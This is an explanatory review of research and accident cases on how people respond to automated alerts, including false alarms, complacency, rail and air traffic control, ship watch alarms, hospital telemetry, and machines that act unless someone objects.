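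If the two routes are separate, an aid that gives many false alarms but never misses a fault should not reduce reliance, because there is never a fault when it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this prediction with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its permitted range in half of the 80 trials, and the student then had to press a key. Three of the four groups had an aid that spoke a word when it detected a fault. The researchers told these groups whether the aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect.

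| Aid | Errors in 80 trials | Average response time to a correct alert |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.91 s (same faults, no alert) |
| Perfect | None | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 false alarms | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 32 misses | 0.37 s |

People with the aid that gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a correct alert as people with the perfect aid. They were even slower than people with no aid. They still took its alerts into account, since they reported a fault after 93 per cent of the correct ones but only 35 per cent of the false ones. They seem to have checked the gauge before answering, which took time.

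Misses did not slow people's responses to alerts. The aid that missed faults never gave a false alarm, and people answered its few alerts as fast as those of the perfect aid. They also caught 95 per cent of the faults it missed, which shows that they were watching the gauge closely.

Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by people's errors in the joystick task during the seconds before any fault or alert. A person who trusts the aid's silence can ignore the gauge in those seconds and concentrate on the joystick. Tracking error averaged 182 with the aid that missed faults and 243 with the aid that gave false alarms, compared with about 100 to 130 in the other two groups. People with the false-alarm-prone aid were therefore probably watching the gauge during silence, even though that aid never missed a fault. False alarms weakened both compliance and reliance, while misses weakened only reliance.

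One possible reason is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and come to see the aid as generally faulty. The extra alerts may also have directly disrupted the joystick task. Or people may have looked at the gauge in advance so they could judge the next alert faster. In that case, some of the apparent loss of reliance came from preparing for alerts, not from distrusting the aid when it was silent.

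Earlier drone experiments had suggested the same thing. In one by Dixon and Wickens, pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored four gauges with the help of an aid. The aid's misses affected only the measures of reliance. Its false alarms seemed to affect both reliance and compliance, but the measures were too insensitive to be conclusive. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues used a similar set-up and tracked people's eyes. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew people's gaze towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

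The 2006 experiment had only eight people in each group, and the researchers excluded one participant for unusually poor tracking. Each imperfect aid produced either false alarms or misses, whereas most real detectors produce both. The screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the participant had been right. At work, someone who ignores an alert may never learn whether it was false, and may learn of a missed problem only after it has caused harm.

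The experiment did not measure trust itself. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, a 2016 doctoral dissertation, argues that trust mediates the link between false alarms and compliance. But a person who knows that an aid gives 32 false alarms in 80 trials has good reason to check its alerts, regardless of how they feel about it.

### When danger is rare

An accurate detector can still produce mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 95 per cent of dangerous cases but also flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are dangerous and the detector catches 95 of them. The other 99,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 5 per cent of them, producing 4,995 false alarms. Of the 5,090 total alerts, 95 are real, or about 1 in 54.

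Written as a formula, with *d* for the share of cases that are dangerous, *c* for the share of those that the detector catches and *f* for the share of harmless cases that set it off, this is

share of alerts that are real = cd / (cd + f(1 − d)).

The table shows how the result changes with each of the three numbers.

| Dangerous cases | Dangerous cases caught | Harmless cases that set off an alert | Alerts that are real |
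|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 1 in 54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 5% | 1 in 51 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 1 in 12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 5% | 1 in 6 |

Catching every dangerous case would make the alerts only slightly more believable, because nearly all the alerts come from harmless cases. Reducing the false-alarm rate would help far more. When the original detector stays silent, only 5 of 94,910 cases are dangerous, or about 1 in 19,000. Someone supervising this detector therefore has good reason to doubt its alerts and trust its silence, as did the group with false alarms in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues.

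If 1 in 54 such alerts is real, answering them all is worthwhile only when the harm prevented outweighs the time spent on all 54 answers. At two minutes each, they take 108 minutes, which is worthwhile to prevent a death but not to prevent a fault that takes half an hour to repair.

If a five-second look at another reading can separate real alerts from false ones, a person can check 54 alerts in four and a half minutes and respond fully only to those that pass. The students with the false-alarm-prone aid seem to have made similar checks, which made them about 1.3 seconds slower than people with a perfect aid. That delay is harmless on a ship with ten minutes to spare but could be serious for a driver who has two seconds to react.

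Discounting alerts becomes dangerous when people keep doing it after conditions change. Suppose a person learns in calm conditions that 1 alert in 54 is real, and then a storm raises the share of dangerous cases to 1 in 100. Now 1 alert in 6 is real, but the alerts sound the same. Responding late, which would have been reasonable in calm conditions, could now be a serious mistake.

### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

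Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for a cry wolf effect in radar records of 497 such alerts from five facilities (*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, 2009). They recorded whether each alert was true, whether and how soon an aircraft then changed its path, and whether the aircraft came closer than the rules allow.

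Forty-seven per cent of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more late or missing responses to true alerts, nor did they lose separation between aircraft more often. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

That last finding probably explains much of the result. A controller can see a conflict developing on radar, so the alert is a backup. A nurse in another patient's room depends on the alert to learn of a problem, so doubting it is riskier for the nurse than for the controller.

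More than half of the alerts were true, compared with 1 in 54 in the worked example, so a controller who took every alert seriously would usually have been right. Five facilities are also too few to rule out a small effect. The radar record shows that an aircraft changed course, but not whether the controller was responding to the alert or had already planned the change.

In a far less accurate West African system, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). The system produced only about one alert a day, so the alerts would have taken up little of the controllers' time. The greater risk is that controllers stop believing them. The article warns that if false conflict alerts sound the same as other alarms, controllers may disregard system alerts more generally.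 Only two of the conflict alerts were true, which is too few to measure whether the controllers had become slower to respond to real conflicts.

### Complacency and competing tasks

Errors that occur while the automation is silent are harder to study because there is no alert from which to time a person's response. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be one of the same experiments in more detail.

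Twenty-four adults worked on a flight simulation with three tasks. They used a joystick to keep a target centred and moved fuel between tanks, while automation monitored four gauges and corrected the faults it detected. Each ten-minute block had 16 gauge faults. When the automation missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the person had to notice the fault and press a key. If they did not, the software corrected the fault 10 seconds after it began.

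In one group, the automation's reliability stayed the same throughout. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half the group and 9 for the other half. In the second group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

People whose automation varied in reliability soon became good at catching its failures, detecting more than 80 per cent after the fourth block. The detection rate stayed low among people whose automation had constant reliability. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off, so people had to catch every fault themselves. The constant group then improved but still caught fewer faults than the variable group.

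Response times did not differ with reliability, but each fault disappeared after 10 seconds, so a person who would have noticed it at 12 seconds counted as missing it. Some of those misses might have been late interventions if the task had allowed more time. The response times are therefore only weak evidence that complacency makes people miss failures without slowing them down.

The result appeared only when people had other tasks to do. In the 1993 article, people who only had to monitor the gauges detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Trust in the automation may therefore do little harm until something else needs the person's attention, and then affect which task they neglect.

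Surprisingly, people in the constant group did about equally badly whether their automation caught 14 faults or 9. If high reliability alone caused complacency, people with the worse automation should have watched it more closely. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected consistency to matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when it behaves the same way each time they encounter it. The result fits that idea, but each half of the group had so few people that the study could have missed a moderate difference between them.

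### Does a missed failure prove too little checking?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missing a failure does not by itself show complacency. Someone with several tasks cannot watch them all at once, so even a person who divides their attention as well as possible will miss some failures. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often a person should check and then show that the person checked less often.

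If a fault stays visible for 10 seconds and a person glances at the gauges every 20 seconds, they will miss half the faults. To catch every fault, they would have to look at least every 10 seconds, or 60 times in ten minutes. If the automation catches 14 of 16 faults, those 60 glances would catch only the two it missed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a missed fault matters and how much each glance disrupts the person's other tasks.

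The experiment's instructions strengthen the objection. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks because the gauges would be automated, but also told them that the automation could fail and that they had to supervise it. A participant who rarely looked at the gauges may have been following the instruction to focus on the other tasks.

People with variable automation caught more failures without doing significantly worse on the other two tasks, so people with constant automation could probably have checked the gauges more often with little effect on those tasks. But the study had only 24 people, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that extra checking did not hurt performance at all. Researchers could record eye movements to see how often each person looked at the gauges, then compare that with the best checking schedule for that failure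 rate.

### More automation and slower recovery

When automation takes over more of a task, people usually perform better while it works and worse when it fails. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation depends on how much of the task it does, from gathering and analysing information to recommending an action and carrying it out. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in Linda Onnasch and colleagues' 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, a higher degree of automation reduced workload and improved routine performance, but worsened people's awareness of the situation and their performance after a failure.

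Griffiths and colleagues tested the effect with 204 students in a simulation of air traffic control. The students had to accept aircraft into their sector, hand them off as they left, and prevent conflicts. With less automation, the software highlighted all pairs of aircraft flying at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided which pairs would conflict. With more automation, the software resolved conflicts by changing one aircraft's altitude. Each student had 30 conflicts over three half-hour sessions, and both kinds of automation failed on the same six.

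Students with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts that the automation missed. The average times exclude conflicts that a student never resolved. The groups resolved about the same share of the missed conflicts, and the difference was not significant.

The slower response may come from weaker awareness of the traffic, but the experiment did not measure awareness. Practice may also explain the difference, since students with less automation kept resolving conflicts themselves throughout the sessions. These students responded faster to missed conflicts, but they also tried more often to separate aircraft that were not in conflict, so they were readier to step in whether or not there was a problem.

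Students trusted the higher-degree automation more and were slower to correct its failures, but they were more likely to correct a failure when their trust was higher than usual. Every three minutes, the simulation paused and students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. When a student's trust rose one point above their own average, their odds of resolving the next conflict the automation missed improved by a factor of 1.36. A one-point rise in workload reduced those odds by a factor of 1.75. Trust did not predict response time.

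An earlier experiment by the same research group found that people responded more slowly after their trust rose, particularly if they already trusted the automation more than others did. The 2025 study used the same higher-degree automation but did not reproduce this result. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that a rise in trust may sometimes mean that people have gotten better at predicting what the automation will do. Someone who can predict when it will fail may trust it more in general and still catch its failures, so a trust rating alone is a poor predictor of whether a person will step in.

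### Rail signallers and understanding

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 British rail signallers who each had at least five years' experience with Automated Route Setting. This system sets the route for each timetabled train and decides which late train goes first, but does not show the signaller which route it will set next. Signallers can override it by setting a route before it does, or by switching it off for one section of track.

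An observer recorded what each signaller was doing every 5 seconds for 90 minutes in the late afternoon. On average, signallers spent 48 per cent of the time only monitoring, 9 per cent intervening (range 1 to 19 per cent) and 22 per cent on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or reading a newspaper. Some signallers sat upright with a hand on the trackball while waiting for the right moment to step in, and leaned back and watched at other times.

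The signallers also rated 19 statements about the automation. Balfe and colleagues compared signallers who had intervened more than others at the same workstation with those who had intervened less. Those who intervened less were more likely to agree that they trusted the system, understood how it worked and understood why it made its decisions. The groups differed on only one of six statements about reliability and competence. Monitoring time was not related to any of the ratings.

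This result differs from laboratory findings that reliability and competence matter most to trust. But everyone in the study used the same system and agreed that it performed well in normal conditions, so reliability could not explain much of the difference in their trust. The result shows that understanding can matter among people who use equally reliable automation, but we can't tell from it what would happen if the automation became less reliable.

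The comparison also involved only 13 people, eight who intervened little and five who intervened a lot. It covered 19 statements for each of three kinds of activity, and about three of those 57 tests would be significant by chance. Balfe and colleagues found nine significant results, so chance probably doesn't explain all of them, though any single one could be due to chance.

Signallers who intervened less were more likely to agree that the system gives explicit information about what it will do, although it doesn't show which route it will set. This suggests that the ratings partly reflect a general liking for the system. A signaller who is happy with the automation may rate it highly on everything, including being easy to understand.

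The study also does not show whether the frequent interventions were unnecessary. Stepping in early may prevent a delay that nobody else foresees, and signallers who step in less may be letting small delays pass. One signaller intervened far more on one day than on another, although the same workstation was running smoothly on both. The signaller's trust and understanding presumably changed little between the two days, so something else must also affect how often people step in.

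### The *Royal Majesty*

Long reliable service can build trust that is no longer warranted when the system fails. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 1997 report, the cable to its satellite antenna came loose within about an hour. The receiver then began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, without accounting for wind or current. It sounded an alarm for about a second and showed the change in small letters on its screen. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates.

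The ship drifted off course for more than 33 hours. The officers regularly plotted its position, but took every position from the same satellite receiver. None of them checked those positions against Loran-C, a separate radio-navigation system that was available.

As the ship neared the coast, one officer accepted a radar echo in roughly the expected place as the buoy he was looking for. The next officer did not see the second buoy but told the captain that he had. Lookouts reported unexpected lights and later blue and white water ahead. The ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. The Board listed the officers' overreliance on the automation among the causes, along with poor training, flaws in the bridge system's design, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course.

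The officers had reason to trust the receiver because it had given them good positions for years. But that experience was with a satellite signal, so it gave them no evidence of how the receiver would behave without one. The officers also had far more time than the captains or drivers in the earlier studies, and responding faster to alerts would not have helped once they had missed the brief alarm.

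Checking more often would not have helped them either, because each new plot used the same wrong information and appeared to confirm that the ship was on course. Someone counting their checks could have thought them diligent. One comparison with Loran-C late in the voyage would have revealed that the ship was miles from its plotted position.

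## What happens when warnings are handed to someone or something else?

Several officers took turns on watch aboard the *Royal Majesty*, but none caught the error because they all relied on the same receiver. Adding a person or a machine to a warning system can save time and catch mistakes, but only if that person or machine checks something that would otherwise go unchecked.

There are four main ways to delegate warnings. A colleague can look at each alert first and decide whether to pass it on. A timer can pass on any alert that nobody has answered. A machine can filter which alerts a person sees. Or a machine can announce what it is about to do and go ahead unless a person objects. An AI agent on auto-approve goes further and acts without waiting for an objection.

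| Arrangement | Time saved | Time added | Who may wrongly assume what |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague looks first | The responsible person skips the alerts that the colleague dismisses | The colleague's queue, review and explanation | The responsible person takes the lack of a call to mean that all is well |
| A timer passes on unanswered alerts | An unanswered alert stops waiting for one absent person | The full timer, before anyone else hears | The backup takes silence to mean that the first person is watching |
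| A machine filters alerts | The person sorts fewer alerts | Usually very little, unless the machine wrongly holds an alert back | The person assumes that the machine detects everything important |
| A machine acts unless someone objects | The machine doesn't wait for approval | A fixed pause before each action | The organisation takes silence to mean that someone checked |

These mistakes are easy to make because silence is ambiguous. A nurse who gets no call can't tell whether the patient is well or the technician was looking at another screen.

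### When is a first reviewer worth having?

When a colleague looks first, a real warning leads to action only if the colleague passes it on and the second person acts on it. If a technician passes on 95 per cent of real warnings and a nurse acts on 95 per cent of those, about 90 per cent lead to action (0.95 × 0.95). Adding a third, equally reliable person would lower this to about 86 per cent.

In return, the chain can greatly reduce waiting. In the simple queue model, an expert who gets 27 alerts an hour and spends 2 minutes on each starts on an alert after an average of 18 minutes. Suppose a less specialised colleague first checks all 27, spending 1 minute on each, and passes on nine. An alert that is passed on waits an average of 49 seconds for the colleague, takes a minute to check, and then waits 51 seconds for the expert. The expert starts on it after about 2 minutes 40 seconds on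 average.

Whether this is worth the lost warnings depends on the deadline. The table assumes the expert acts on 95 per cent of the real warnings they reach in time.

| The expert must start within | Real warnings acted on, expert alone | With a colleague looking first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 43 in 100 | 88 in 100 |
| 1 hour | 91 in 100 | 90 in 100 |
| No limit | 95 in 100 | 90 in 100 |

The colleague helps much less when the expert isn't busy. At 15 alerts an hour, with a third passed on as before, the average time before the expert starts falls only from 2 minutes to 1 minute 44 seconds.

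Adding a second expert would work better than adding a first reviewer. If two experts take alerts from one shared queue, the mean wait at 27 alerts an hour is about 30 seconds. Only one person handles each alert, so about 95 in 100 real warnings lead to action. A first reviewer makes the most sense where experts are too scarce or expensive to add another.

### Technicians who watch hospital monitors

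Some hospitals employ technicians who watch the heart monitors of many patients from one room, sometimes in a different building, and call the ward when they see a problem. Daniel Cantillon and colleagues described one such unit, run by the Cleveland Clinic, in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2016. Over 13 months, it handled monitoring orders for 99,048 patients and sent 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units, or about 17 per unit per day. Just under half of the notifications concerned heart rhythm or circulation. By comparison, the children filmed in Philadelphia for the 2017 study each had about 21 alarms per hour. The patients and monitors were too different for a close comparison, but the gap suggests that a central unit can do much of the sorting nurses would otherwise do.

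Emergency teams went to 3,243 of the monitored patients. In 979 cases, the patient's heart rhythm or rate had changed within the previous hour, and the technicians detected and accurately reported 772 of those changes, or 79 per cent. If nurses acted on 95 per cent of the reports, the reports would lead to action on about 75 per cent of the changes. The other patients may still have received help, because staff at the bedside may have noticed the change themselves.

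The technicians could also call the emergency team directly, without going through the nurse, and did so for 105 patients. In 27 of these cases, the call gave advance warning of a cardiac arrest, and 25 of those patients regained circulation. These results show what technicians detected and reported, but not how long nurses took to reach the patient after a call.

Noa Segall and colleagues (2015) measured response speed, though only the technician's, in a randomised experiment, *Patient Load Effects on Response Time to Critical Arrhythmias in Cardiac Telemetry*. They assigned 42 participants to watch between 16 and 48 simulated patients each, and those with the heaviest load responded more slowly to a lethal heart rhythm. A hospital that gives each technician more patients to save money may therefore move the delay from the ward to the monitoring room, where the nurses can't see it.

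Faster detection may also fail to improve patient outcomes. Marjorie Funk and colleagues (1997) compared periods with and without a dedicated monitor watcher and found no significant difference in deaths.

### Do people check less when someone else is checking?

Two people can also examine the same warnings, so that either can act. A warning then goes unnoticed only if both miss it. If each catches 95 per cent of warnings and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.05², or 99.75 per cent.

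When two people check the same warnings, each may relax because the other is there. If both drop to catching 70 per cent, together they catch 1 − 0.3², or 91 per cent, which is less than one attentive checker would catch alone. The pair does better than that checker only if each still catches at least 78 per cent.

It is optimistic to assume that two checkers miss things independently, because people with the same training and the same screen tend to overlook the same things. Suppose the second relaxed checker misses half of the 30 per cent that the first one misses, instead of 30 per cent of it. The pair then catches only 85 per cent.

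Experiments give some support to the worry. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone at a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid failed to point out and to follow its wrong advice. If the crew members had checked independently and as carefully as people working alone, the crews should have missed much less. Either they checked less, or both relied on the aid and so made the same errors.

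In a more recent experiment, reported in *Lean Back or Lean In?* (2023), Dietlind Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch had 42 people look for defects in images of circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half were told that a robot had already inspected the boards. Both groups spent about the same time and searched about the same area. But late in the task, after the robot had proved reliable, the people working with it found an average of 3.3 defects, compared with 4.2 for those working alone.

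That is about a fifth fewer. If two human checkers who each caught 95 per cent alone relaxed by the same proportion, each would catch about 74 per cent, and together they would catch at most 93 per cent. This calculation assumes that people relax as much with a human partner as with a robot, which may not be true. Neither experiment measured how soon anyone intervened.

The people working with the robot also rated their own effort and sense of responsibility about as highly as the people working alone did. They seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them. If a manager had asked, they would probably have said, honestly, that they were still checking properly.

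### The ship's watch alarm

An officer alone on a ship's bridge at night may fall asleep or collapse without anyone else knowing. The bridge watch alarm is a timer meant to catch this. Under IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002), the officer has to press a button or otherwise show activity within a set period, which can be from 3 to 12 minutes. If the officer does nothing, the alarm goes through four stages.

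| Stage | Time since last reset, shortest setting | Time since last reset, longest setting |
|---|---|---|
| A light flashes on the bridge | 3 min | 12 min |
| An alarm sounds on the bridge | 3 min 15 s | 12 min 15 s |
| An alarm sounds where the master or backup officer is | 3 min 30 s | 12 min 30 s |
| An alarm sounds for other crew who can take action | 5 min | 14 min |

On larger ships, the gap before the last stage can be up to 3 minutes, to give the backup time to reach the bridge. Cargo ships can instead sound the alarm for everyone at once. A ship may also have an emergency button that officers can press to call the backup for help immediately.

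The captains surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand an emergency. If an officer collapsed just after resetting a 12-minute alarm, such a captain would be ready to act about 15.4 minutes later. A ship at 16 knots would travel 4.1 nautical miles in that time, compared with 1.7 if the alarm were set to 3 minutes.

With the shorter setting, an officer could have to reset the alarm about 80 times in a four-hour watch instead of 20, which is a nuisance and gives the officer a reason to want it off. The standard reduces the number of presses by allowing other bridge equipment to reset the alarm when that equipment registers the officer's activity. But an automatic reset is useful only if the activity shows that the officer is alert.

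The designers anticipated some ways of defeating the alarm. Holding down a reset button doesn't postpone it, and the buttons must be in places with a proper view outside. Only the master should have access to the settings. The standard also includes an automatic mode that runs the alarm only when the ship's heading or track control is on. Lloyd's Register has told shipowners about later IMO guidance not to use that mode, because it doesn't meet the requirements of SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea. The other provisions have lasted, and IEC's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2026), a draft technical standard for the equipment, still incorporates the 2002 document.

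### The *NCL Salten* and the *Solong*

The container ship *NCL Salten* ran aground in Norway on 22 May 2025. The second officer admitted that he had fallen asleep, according to Baird Maritime's *Norwegian probe reveals containership's bridge alarms had been switched off*. The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025) reports that an inspection after the grounding confirmed that the watch alarm, which is meant to respond when an officer falls asleep, was off. Had it been on, it would have sounded on the bridge within 12 minutes 15 seconds of his last reset and then woken a colleague, but whether that would have been soon enough depends on when he fell asleep.

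On 10 March 2025, the container ship *Solong* hit the *Stena Immaculate*, a tanker anchored off the English coast, at about 16 knots. The collision killed Mark Angelo Pernia, a seaman at the *Solong*'s bow. In February 2026, a London jury convicted the *Solong*'s captain, Vladimir Motin, of gross negligence manslaughter, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

The captain was alone on watch when the ships collided. He testified that he had seen the tanker and had tried but failed to switch from autopilot to manual steering. In *R v Vladimir Motin*, the trial judge, Baker (2026), thought it more likely that the captain had not kept a proper lookout from about 10:00 ship's time and noticed the tanker only at the moment of impact, just before 10:47. The chief engineer and the cook were on the bridge with him for 20 to 30 minutes of that period.

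The captain had plenty of time to respond, since the tanker would have been on his ship's radar for about 36 minutes, according to the prosecution's case as reported in The Maritime Executive's *Prosecutors Assert Stena Immaculate Collision was “Entirely Avoidable”* (2026). The article also says that the captain had turned the watch alarm off, and that the second officer said it had been off since at least December 2024, when the officer joined the ship. The rule that only the captain can change the alarm's settings does not stop the captain from turning it off.

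There was also no seaman on lookout to serve as a second pair of eyes. The captain told the court that he had assigned Pernia as lookout but that Pernia was helping with repairs because visibility never fell below 2 nautical miles (The Maritime Executive's *Solong Captain Denies Falling Asleep Before Hitting Stena Immaculate* (2026)). The interim report of Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) put visibility in the area at between 0.25 and 2 miles. It also found that neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge (The Maritime Executive's *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility*). At 16 knots, a lookout would have had seven and a half minutes to raise the alarm if he could see 2 miles, but less than a minute if he could see a quarter of a mile, so radar mattered more than eyesight.

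Baker said it would be speculative to claim that the watch alarm would have prevented the collision, and he made no such finding. On his account, the captain was on the bridge but neglecting the lookout, and the alarm can't detect that if the person keeps pressing the button. With a 12-minute setting, the light would have flashed about three times between 10:00 and the collision, the last time with almost 3 miles to go. A flash might have made the captain look up and see the tanker, or he might have pressed the button and gone back to whatever was distracting him.

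Switching off the alarm on the *NCL Salten* therefore removed a defence against the failure that occurred, while the alarm on the *Solong* might have made no difference even if it had been on. In both cases the rest of the crew had reason to think that an officer was watching, and they received no signal to the contrary.

MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel BBC Marmara* (2023) lists the removal of the lookout and the watch alarm among the safety issues in an earlier grounding, that of a cargo ship off western Scotland in 2021. Accident records like these three can't show how often ships sail without these safeguards, or how often a working alarm has prevented a grounding.

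### Electronic lookouts

An electronic lookout uses cameras and other sensors to detect vessels and hazards, and alerts the officer to the ones that matter. It doesn't tire, so it avoids the problem of an officer falling asleep on watch. Laursen (2026), in *Tech Talk*, cites the MAIB's remark that humans make poor monitors.

The article draws mostly on people who develop such systems, but they acknowledge what a human lookout adds. Kalevi Tervo, of the engineering company ABB, says that lookouts use their initiative and do jobs that aren't in any procedure. Douglas Owen, a human factors consultant, says a lookout who knows the ship's plan may step in when the officer is distracted. A machine that only reports objects wouldn't do that. Tervo thinks electronic lookouts are most useful in good weather on the open sea, where little changes and people get bored. The bridge might even be left unattended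 in such conditions.

Leaving a machine to raise the warnings would change the officer's job from watching to waiting for a call. If the machine catches 95 per cent of real hazards and the officer deals with 95 per cent of its alerts in time, together they handle about 90 per cent of real hazards. An officer who waits in a cabin loses the chance to catch some of the hazards that the machine misses. A designer can lower the machine's alert threshold so that it misses fewer hazards, but it will then raise more false alarms.

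The article's evidence covers acceptance and technical performance. In one trial, people tried to distinguish routes chosen by software from routes chosen by humans, and the software's choices fell in the middle of the range. This result may make sailors more comfortable with the software, but it doesn't show how soon an officer would respond when the software is wrong.

### A digital assistant for traffic operators

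On some coasts, vessel traffic service operators watch shipping from shore and advise crews by radio. They must pick out the few unusual movements from a large amount of information. *Evaluation of a Digital Assistant Concept for Vessel Traffic Service Operators* (Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gothenburg in 2009. An operator plotted a radar track that was moving oddly outside his area. It had no transponder data, so he took it for a fishing vessel. About half an hour later, the crew of the tanker *Maria M* reported that they had run aground. Investigators concluded that the operator should have reacted to the track, though they also blamed problems on the ship's bridge.

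The researchers tested an assistant that pointed out such problems, for example a ship leaving its route, heading for shallow water or losing its transponder signal. In some scenarios it first informed the operator and later suggested a solution or acted itself. A person simulated the assistant by triggering its messages from another computer. Four operators with 6 to 18 years' experience each used it for about 90 minutes and were then interviewed.

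The operators found the messages relevant and thought the assistant could help under heavy workload. But the messages appeared on a different part of the display from the ships concerned, which drew attention away from the traffic. One message, though perhaps accurate, also came at the wrong time. The assistant told an operator who was dealing with a ship dragging its anchor that he had not looked at another area for 20 minutes.

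The operators handed over some tasks but wanted to make urgent contact with ships themselves. They can hear over the radio whether the crew has understood. One operator pointed out that the wrong person on board might press "acknowledge" without understanding the message. The watch alarm has the same weakness, since pressing its button shows that someone is there but not that they have looked outside.

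These results are opinions. The researchers recorded eye movements, but the article analyses only notes, video and interviews and reports no response times. The results can help a designer improve the next version of the assistant, but they don't show whether an operator using it would have warned the *Maria M* in time.

### When the machine acts unless someone objects

A machine that waits for approval may wait too long if its supervisor is busy. If it instead goes ahead after a fixed time, the delay is limited, but an unread notice has the same effect as an approval.

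The queue model shows how often that could happen. Suppose a machine announces 15 actions an hour and carries each out 2 minutes later, while one person reviews the notices in order, taking 2 minutes over each. About 30 per cent of the actions would happen before the reviewer had started on them. At 27 actions an hour, the share would be 81 per cent. Someone who saw few objections in the record might conclude that the reviewer agreed with nearly everything.

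A simulator experiment in Norway tested how well people use a short window to intervene when they have nothing else to do. Seven deck officers supervised an automated ship through eight traffic situations in a fjord. When the ship detected a possible conflict, the officer went to the bridge and saw the planned manoeuvre on a chart. The ship would carry it out after one to two minutes unless the officer took control. Independent experts had judged beforehand that half of the plans needed intervention.

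One officer took control in seven of the eight situations, stopping all four bad plans in time but also overriding three of the four good ones. Another took control only twice, and so let at least two bad plans go ahead. Officers did well in simple traffic but worse in complicated traffic. In one complicated situation, five of the seven intervened unnecessarily, and two of them brought the ship dangerously close to another vessel without realising it.

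The officers' own ratings of how well they understood the system's reasoning didn't predict how accurately they intervened, but seven officers are too few to settle whether understanding helps. The rail signallers who felt they understood their automation intervened less, though not necessarily more accurately.

Some of the unnecessary interventions had causes other than time pressure. The quickest came 15 seconds after the notice, with at least 45 seconds still to go. Several officers said they had taken over because they wanted to carry out the manoeuvre immediately. They agreed with the plan but had no way to tell the ship to start early, so their agreement counted as an override. A button to approve the plan would have let them skip the rest of the wait.

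This experiment comes closer than the trial of the digital assistant to measuring whether people intervene in time, because it checked whether each decision met a deadline. But the officers knew from the notice when to pay attention, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have noticed a problem without it. It also didn't compare windows of different lengths, so its results can't establish whether one to two minutes is enough.

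Some machines act without giving people a chance to object. *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) describes what probably happened on the cruise ship *Viking Sky* off Norway on 23 March 2019. That morning, the four diesel generators produced 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, each of which cleared within seconds. In the afternoon, while the ship was in a storm close to shore, the generators shut themselves down to avoid damage. The ship lost all power with 1,373 people on board and drifted to within about a ship's length of running aground before the crew restored some power.

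The shutdown protected the engines but endangered the ship. Porathe argues that the crew should have been able to postpone it, because sheltered water was only half an hour away. He proposes a display for remote operators that shows what the automation plans to do, counts down to the moment it will act, and offers alternatives. He also proposes that the ship adjust to how quickly its operator can be expected to respond. These ideas still need testing, but they address a weakness of a fixed window, which is the same length whether or not the operator is at the desk.

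### Leaving people only one choice

A machine can also limit how a person can respond to an alert. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested this with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten flights. When a flight ran into trouble, a sound alerted them, and ten seconds later six possible actions appeared. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI had greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six choices and others with four, two or one.

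In the first nine flights, the choices the AI left always included the right one. People left with one choice naturally did better than the rest, and they also decided faster. But people with two choices were neither more accurate nor faster than people with six, even though the AI had removed four wrong answers.

Every available action in the tenth flight led to a crash. Afterwards, people who had been given one choice felt less responsible than those given two, four or six, who all felt about equally responsible. Faas and colleagues suggest that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

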